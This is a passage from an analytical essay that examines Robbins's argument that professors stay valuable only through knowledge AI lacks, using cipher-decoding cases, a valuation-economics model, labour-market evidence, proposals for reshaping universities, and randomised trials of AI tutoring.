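The evidence from mathematics and AI research has little bearing on professors who teach physical skills, because all of that work happens on a computer. The Herculaneum papyri, scrolls carbonised by the eruption of Vesuvius in 79 AD, are a better case. Unrolling them could destroy them, so researchers now X-ray them and use AI to find the writing inside. In June 2026 a team in Italy announced the first complete virtual unrolling of a scroll, a treatise on ethics, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026).

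Somebody had to scan the scroll before AI could do anything with it, so physical skill still mattered. But handling papyrus and running a scanner are different skills from understanding Greek ethics. Universities have long employed technicians to run equipment, so Robbins would need to explain why the people who teach these physical skills should be professors.

Her dismissal of social science also fits poorly with her own argument. She told Kang that it is "already on its way out" because AI can do it. That may be true of a paper that reanalyses a public dataset, but an anthropologist who spends a year in a village observes it in person and brings back notes that no model has had access to. The anthropologist's expertise should remain valuable for the same reasons as that of the historian in the archive.

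### Sources nobody has read

In 1809 Napoleon's stepson Eugène, the viceroy of Italy, sent a message in cipher on Napoleon's behalf to Marshal Marmont, who was on the eastern shore of the Adriatic, far from any other French troops. The letter gave the positions of French and allied troops in two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. It ended up undeciphered in a public online academic archive.

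In September 2026 Carter Church, a 27-year-old AI engineer, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an image of the letter and one prompt. Six hours later he had the decoded text, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. Church argued that there was "essentially zero chance" that a wrong key would produce coherent text that also fitted the history. He told the news agency AFP that he had needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period.

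Church asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, to verify the solution. By mid-October people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on Tomokiyo's list, and nearly all of those solutions came within a month. Another codebreaker told him, "I feel useless." Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to hold out for years, because AI has less relevant data to work with.

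The letter was an unread source of the kind that Robbins expects to protect a scholar. It had stayed unread because deciphering it would have taken weeks, and historians had "more important problems to solve", as Church put it. Once AI could do the work in six hours, an amateur could decipher it before a historian did. Sources that exist only on paper protect a scholar better, because somebody has to find and photograph them. A historian would also still have to explain what, if anything, the letter changes about our understanding of the 1809 campaign, though she would be competing with the model on that interpretation.

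AI is also transcribing archives too large for people to read. A project at Notre Dame in Paris trained a system to transcribe 14,600 Latin pages of the cathedral's medieval records, which the project's leader, Julie Claustre, thinks would take several decades by hand. The Straits Times reports that the system recognises between 88 and 94 per cent of characters correctly. If the errors fall at random, it will get every letter of a five-letter word right only 53 to 73 per cent of the time. Anyone quoting a passage will want somebody who reads medieval Latin to check it.

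Historians gain from this too. Claustre says automation allows "inquiries that were not previously possible", and her project has already turned up information about the cathedral's staff, its building work and its care of abandoned children. Historians will have more to study, but a scholar will less often be the only person who has read a document.

### Robbins's plans for the archives

Robbins herself wants AI to read more of the archives. In the forum by Mounk and colleagues, she repeats a 2024 proposal that universities build private AI systems that incorporate their libraries, databases and archives. "The university or consortium that does this first will be ahead", she writes.

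A university with an AI built on its own archives would be ahead of other universities, and perhaps of the public chatbots. But a professor who has spent twenty years in those archives would no longer be ahead of her own university's AI. Her memo might pass if the dean checked it against ChatGPT but fail if he checked it against the university's system. The university, like the café chain's head office, would then own a codified version of what its expert knows.

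Translation raises the same problem. Robbins lists untranslated manuscripts among the sources that AI has not processed, and she hopes AI will learn to translate Lenape and Miwok. If it does, every scanned manuscript in those languages would come off the list at once. She is surely right to want this, because people would learn things that nobody now knows, but it would not help specialists stay ahead. They might keep their lead for a while because AI has much less text to learn from in Lenape than in Latin. Tomokiyo gives a similar reason why some ciphers remain unsolved.

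Robbins also told Kang that a student of hers working on Marcus Christian, an obscure poet with a hidden influence on others, would "produce a paper that A.I. cannot write". If the student discovers something in unpublished letters, AI could not have found it without access to them. But once she has photographed the letters, a model could probably write the paper.

### "Always a luxury"

A commenter on "Where We Are Headed", an essay by the AI policy writer Dean Ball in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, predicted that "the last mile gap will close but it will always be a luxury". The comment links to Robbins's first last-mile essay and may be hers, though the link doesn't prove it.

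Ball, who apparently wrote the reply, agrees and predicts that people will supervise AI agents and deal with "last-mile/solving tail events", meaning the rare cases that come up at work. He expects this in the near term and "maybe for a very long time to come".

The idea that people will handle the rare cases agents can't and the idea that human expertise will be a luxury don't really agree. If agents can't handle those cases, there is still a gap between experts and AI, and employers will pay for the help because they need it. If that gap closes, nobody needs the expert, and "luxury" has to mean that some customers will pay for a person anyway, as they do for handmade shoes. A professor could make a living that way without knowing anything the model doesn't.

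## Whether the remaining expertise will be valued, and what universities would do

An expert with knowledge the model lacks still needs someone to pay for it. Robbins expects this to get easier, arguing that as AI takes over the standardised 85 to 95 per cent of decisions, the remaining human judgement becomes "both more valuable and more difficult to scale". She doesn't estimate what anyone would pay for it, and a simple example shows that the price could rise or fall.

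### Nine hours out of ten

Suppose that valuing a house takes ten hours and AI learns to do nine hours of the work, such as finding comparable sales and drafting the report. The valuer still has to visit the house and settle on a figure, which takes an hour. She can now finish ten valuations in the time one used to take. If AI did 85 per cent of the work she could finish just under seven, and at 95 per cent she could finish 20. Each hour of her work supports more finished valuations, and in this sense Robbins is right that the remaining judgement becomes more valuable.

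But a town needs a limited number of valuations. If it needs 100 a month, its valuers used to work 1,000 hours and now work 100. Valuers without enough work will probably offer to work for less, so they may not earn more per hour even though the client gets more out of each hour.

Demand can also grow as the price falls. If valuers keep charging $100 an hour and the AI costs almost nothing, a valuation drops from $1,000 to $100. How much demand responds depends on its elasticity, ε. If ε is constant, cutting the price to a tenth multiplies the number of valuations by 10^ε, and the valuers' monthly hours become

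H = 100 × 10^ε

When ε is 1, people order 1,000 valuations and the valuers are as busy as before. When it is 0.5, the valuers work about 316 hours, a drop of more than two-thirds. Valuations probably have a low elasticity, since few people want one unless they are buying or selling a house. Legal advice may have a higher one, because many people who could use a lawyer can't afford one.

### Expertise that somebody wants

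Autor and Thompson (2026) say in *Expertise*, a set of MIT lecture slides, that expertise matters economically only if it is scarce and serves a goal with market value. They compare American crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn a median of $137,380. Both prevent collisions, but most adults could learn the crossing guard's job quickly.

Robbins tends to argue from scarcity alone. Her knowledge of the African American sonnet is scarce, but it may not have the market value that local knowledge has for a home buyer.

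Autor and Thompson also show why it matters which part of a job the machine takes. Proofreaders' wages rose by 15 per cent relative to other occupations between 1980 and 2018, while the number of proofreaders fell by 60 per cent. A plausible explanation is that spelling checkers took the easy part of the work and left the hard part to fewer, better people. Taxi drivers had the opposite experience. In 2000 there were 40 per cent more of them than in 1980, and by 2018 there were 249 per cent more, but their relative wages had slipped by 5 per cent since 2000. Satellite navigation had made it much less useful to know the streets, so more people could do the job. (Ride-hailing companies also let in drivers whom licensing rules had kept out.)

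Knowing the streets is the kind of local knowledge Robbins describes, and it lost its value once everyone had a map on their phone. She hopes for something closer to the proofreaders' experience, in which far fewer people earned higher pay.

In the model behind the slides, both things can happen to the same occupation. Autor and Thompson rank tasks by difficulty from 0 to 1. An occupation at level φ includes tasks up to that difficulty, machines can do the expert tasks up to level I, and a worker has expertise e. She can do the job only if

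max(e, I) ≥ φ

As I rises towards φ, machines do more of the easier work and the expert's pay goes up. Once I passes φ, anybody with the machine can do the job, and pay drops to the general level. So Robbins's prediction holds in the model until AI reaches the hardest task. The model also assumes that demand is elastic, which rules out a town that wants 100 valuations a month whatever they cost.

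### How professors became interchangeable

Robbins thinks universities made their own experts easy to replace before AI arrived. She told Kang that the first two years of an American degree are now much the same everywhere. State systems define what students should learn from a general education course, and almost 40 per cent of students transfer at least once, so colleges make their courses equivalent to let credits carry over. Students hear that they are special, while universities "tell the faculty, 'You're not special.'" If it doesn't matter who teaches a course, she argues, AI might as well teach it.

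Robbins gives a counterexample from when she was planning a Native American studies major at Sonoma State. A scholar from another university mentioned the thousand Native Harriet Tubmans. A course about a woman who lived near Sonoma a century ago has no equivalent in San Diego, and a national textbook publisher has little reason to print a chapter on her.

This makes the knowledge hard to standardise, but AI could still learn it once a historian published an account of the woman's life. This also doesn't make the course popular. Students near Sonoma might well care about it more than students elsewhere, but they would risk not getting credit for it at another college.

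Robbins says that parents will have to stop asking whether their children can transfer. That would be hard on the student she writes about most sympathetically, her hair stylist. In *Last Mile Education*, she says that he passed eight community college courses over four semesters with ChatGPT's help and plans to transfer to the University of Utah. If the two institutions taught nothing equivalent, he would have to start again.

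### A smaller university

In the February 2025 essay, as excerpted on Marginal Revolution, Robbins calls general education "indefensible" on the grounds that AGI can teach it "more effectively than any human instructor". Most lecture courses would disappear, along with 60 to 70 per cent of faculty posts. Students would instead take research seminars, laboratory and studio sessions, and practicums in which they test hypotheses that AGI has proposed.

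The syllabus loses its importance too. Several states want professors to post their syllabuses online for public inspection, but Robbins thinks this is the wrong thing to inspect. She estimates that the heaviest users of AI get only half of a course's content from the teacher and the syllabus, and perhaps 20 per cent in a general education course. She doesn't explain how she arrived at these figures. She wants legislators to ask whether the professor knows more than AI and knows the students well enough to tell whether they are doing the work. She also wants to stop organising degrees around credit hours, so that students who have mastered the general material can move on.

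They would move on to something close to an apprenticeship. A student would choose a professor for what that professor knows, and the two would go quickly to the edge of the field and do something there, such as printing a new material.

Apprenticeships take a lot of a professor's time, and Robbins wants to cut most professors. A university with 15 students per professor would have 38 to 50 after cuts of 60 to 70 per cent, if enrolment stayed the same. Shorter degrees, which Robbins also suggests, might solve this. She asked Kang why a degree has to take four years, and whether a student might finish in eighteen months. With the same number of new students each year, eighteen-month degrees would cut enrolment at any one time by about 62 per cent, bringing the ratio back to between 14 and 19. But the university would lose more than half of its tuition income unless it charged more per month,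 and students would have eighteen months to get from the basics to the edge of a field.

Robbins's early case depended on knowledge alone. In the longer excerpt in *its later than you think* (2025), a repost on another blog, she says that mentorship, community and critical thinking might be enough for "a four-year social networking summer camp". She wrote that the only defensible reason to keep universities open is to let students learn from people whose expertise exceeds AI's. The blogger who reposted the essay objected that the same test could apply to anyone less clever than AI, including parents. By the autumn Robbins gave more weight to attention. She praised the professor who notices what is holding a student back, and complained that her stylist should be getting "a hell of a lot more feedback". A professor can give that kind of feedback even on material any AI model can cover.

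### Who would award the degree

Kang asked why such a professor would need a university. Robbins said that young billionaires she had met in Austin were wondering the same thing, and that a student might get "the credential from the professor" instead. One of them called this idea OnlyProfessors, after the subscription site OnlyFans. Robbins considers it an alternative if universities won't change, though she worries about what would happen to "the great middle of America".

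The same month, in *How to make a mint off the coming higher ed contraction*, Robbins instead proposed a new company that would keep a registry of what people have learned, verified by examination and separate from any degree. It would begin with the 37.6 million working-age Americans who have some college but no credential. If one per cent of them each recorded three competences at $50 apiece, the company would take in $56 million. Universities would go back to teaching "and let someone else do the certifying".

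These plans don't fit together very well. If professors issue credentials themselves, employers have to take the professor's word, which the registry is meant to avoid. The registry would also need a common scale, and Robbins blames common scales for making professors interchangeable. The registry could work for anatomy or accounting. But if only three people know the African American sonnet well, it would have trouble finding an independent examiner for Robbins's students, because the only other experts would be her two rivals.

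By the summer of 2026, Robbins had become more pessimistic about universities changing at all. In *Universities would prefer not to*, she wrote that a university's value is how far it exceeds the free baseline of what AI knows, and that this baseline keeps rising. Universities can ignore this because nobody else grants degrees. She compares them to the British Post Office, which had a monopoly on telegrams. In 1879 its electrician, William Preece, told a parliamentary committee that Britain had little need of the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys.

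But if students mostly pay for the degree, they may not be paying for the professor's expertise even now. Ending the monopoly would show how much they want that expertise, and specialists could be disappointed.

### "Literally no one cares"

Michael Munger, a political economist at Duke University, expects roughly that. In *Bass-Ackwards*, his reply to the New Yorker interview, he grants for the sake of argument that Robbins knows more than AI about African American sonnets, but answers that "literally no one cares", so there is no demand to give that knowledge a price.

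Munger thinks AI threatens lazy professors because their students aren't learning, however much the professors know. His undergraduates write exams on paper in the classroom and answer questions on the spot, and attendance counts for 20 per cent of the grade. He doubts that he knows more than AI about public choice, his subject, and doesn't think it matters. He sees his job as making students do the work that AI would otherwise do for them.

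Robbins replied beneath the post that she had "no gripe" with it. She wrote that she was showing students that knowledge has an edge and that they can get there, rather than hiding there herself. Munger had mocked her publication on music for people taking psilocybin, and she explained that the project had taught music students at Johns Hopkins how to design an experiment.

The project sounds very good, but it supports Munger's view more than Robbins's. The unusual subject got music students to learn experimental design, which is in every methods textbook. In her reply, Robbins defends the edge as a way of teaching but doesn't say who would pay for knowledge of the edge itself. Her hair stylist's story also fits Munger's account. The stylist watched the films for his film course when they interested him and otherwise let ChatGPT summarise them, because nobody checked.

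Munger's position has its own weakness, since a university might hire cheaper people than professors to take attendance and supervise exams. Kling (2026), in *Education Links, 5/29/2026*, quotes the writer Freddie deBoer, whose view is similar to Munger's, arguing that college works through the social pressure on a reluctant teenager to sit down and read the Federalist Papers. Kling isn't convinced that colleges have found a formula for this. He thinks people go to college because it is the norm, as they once went to church, and that the norm could fade within a couple of generations.

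### Whether AI can teach the basics

Kang objects that students need the basics before they can reach an edge, a claim that can be partly tested. He also sees value in gaining knowledge that computers already have, since people still play chess although computers have been better at it for twenty years. Robbins answers that students will arrive with "a different baseline", but that depends on how well AI teaches them. A reader of *Last Mile Education* added that students in survey courses need to learn how to think, and that collecting information won't teach them this. Two large randomised trials from 2026 give opposite results.

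| | Sierra Leone | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Use of AI | Teachers built it into half of their maths lessons for eight weeks | Students had access to a tutor built into the course |
| Measure | Independently written maths test | Final grades |
| Effect | +0.26 standard deviations | −0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course |

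Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 classrooms in 12 schools to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature or to carry on as usual. The gain in test scores would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, though the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Google was testing its own product, but it hired Oxford MeasurEd to write and run the tests.

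Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* that access to the tutor lowered grades at the University of Maryland by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses, though this was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Activity on the university's online learning system fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Some of that drop could be harmless, if students asked the tutor things they would otherwise have looked up, but the lower grades suggest that not all of it was.

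The teachers probably explain much of the difference. In Sierra Leone they set the objectives, wrote the opening prompts, put the students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Among the students in the AI classrooms, 69 per cent used Gemini for at least the 12 hours that Google had asked for, whereas voluntary take-up of such tools is often about 5 per cent. In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, Ghahramani (2026) described AI as extending teachers' reach without replacing them. Another university trial also suggests that teachers' involvement matters. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found that students using AI tools designed by the instructors themselves gained 0.32 standard deviations on exams that they mostly took in person with pen and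 paper.

Age or subject may also matter. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, compares the Maryland trial with a study by the same researcher that had more hopeful results. In that study, a little maths practice with AI seemed to help struggling middle-school students.

None of these trials put AI in competition with an instructor, so none tests Robbins's claim that it teaches general material better than any human. *StudentBench* (2026) comes closer. It randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and let the AI plan the lessons and set the practice problems. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. That is remarkable for something so cheap and would justify replacing many tutors, but it falls short of Robbins's claim. People studying for an admissions test also have a strong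 reason to do the work.

There is also some evidence for teaching in small groups. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a ten-week university probability course in which some students still handed in homework but were graded for it on their performance in small tutorials. They learned more than students whose homework was graded in the usual way. The comparison group's problem sessions were optional, so those students may have spent less time on the material, which may explain part of the difference. Still, probability is the kind of general knowledge that Robbins's plan would leave to AI.

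The baseline may become more uneven. In Sierra Leone, students whose prior maths skill was one standard deviation above average gained roughly 0.45, while those one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06. At Maryland, the estimated losses were larger among first-generation college students. A professor who starts at the edge would have some students who are ready for it and others much like Kang in his first-year religion course.

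### Novices outside the university

Robbins has written much less about how people become experts outside universities. In notes from 2023, which she published with *Universities would prefer not to*, she predicted that "everyone will need an internship" and that employers would want proof of a graduate's judgement. She hasn't explained who would provide the internships or what the interns would do. Extending her argument to law firms, newsrooms and consultancies shows why these questions are hard to answer.

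Beginners used to learn during many of the nine hours that AI takes over. Junior lawyers developed judgement by spending years reading documents for partners, and clients paid for that work. If AI reads the documents, few clients will pay for a junior to read them as well. A firm can save money by hiring experienced lawyers from its competitors instead of training its own, but this stops working once the competitors do the same. The fall in young people's employment in the payroll study is consistent with this pattern.

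The profession would also need fewer beginners. If demand is fixed, ten valuers can do the work of a hundred, and careers last thirty years, the town needs one new valuer every three years instead of about ten. Whoever chooses that valuer would have far less routine work to judge the candidates by.

AI could supply some of the practice. A junior could value houses that have already sold, or draft advice on old cases, and compare the result with the model's answer and with what happened. This would cost the firm little apart from wages. It should work best where the records are good, so it would mostly teach judgement that AI is also likely to acquire.

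A beginner has to learn local knowledge by spending time with somebody who has it. A new estate agent could learn about the garage band, and how to find out about the next one, by going round the town with Robbins's agent. But the experienced agent has little reason to train a second in a town that now needs only one. Universities pay professors to train people who may later compete with those professors, while a self-employed expert would have to train competitors at her own expense.
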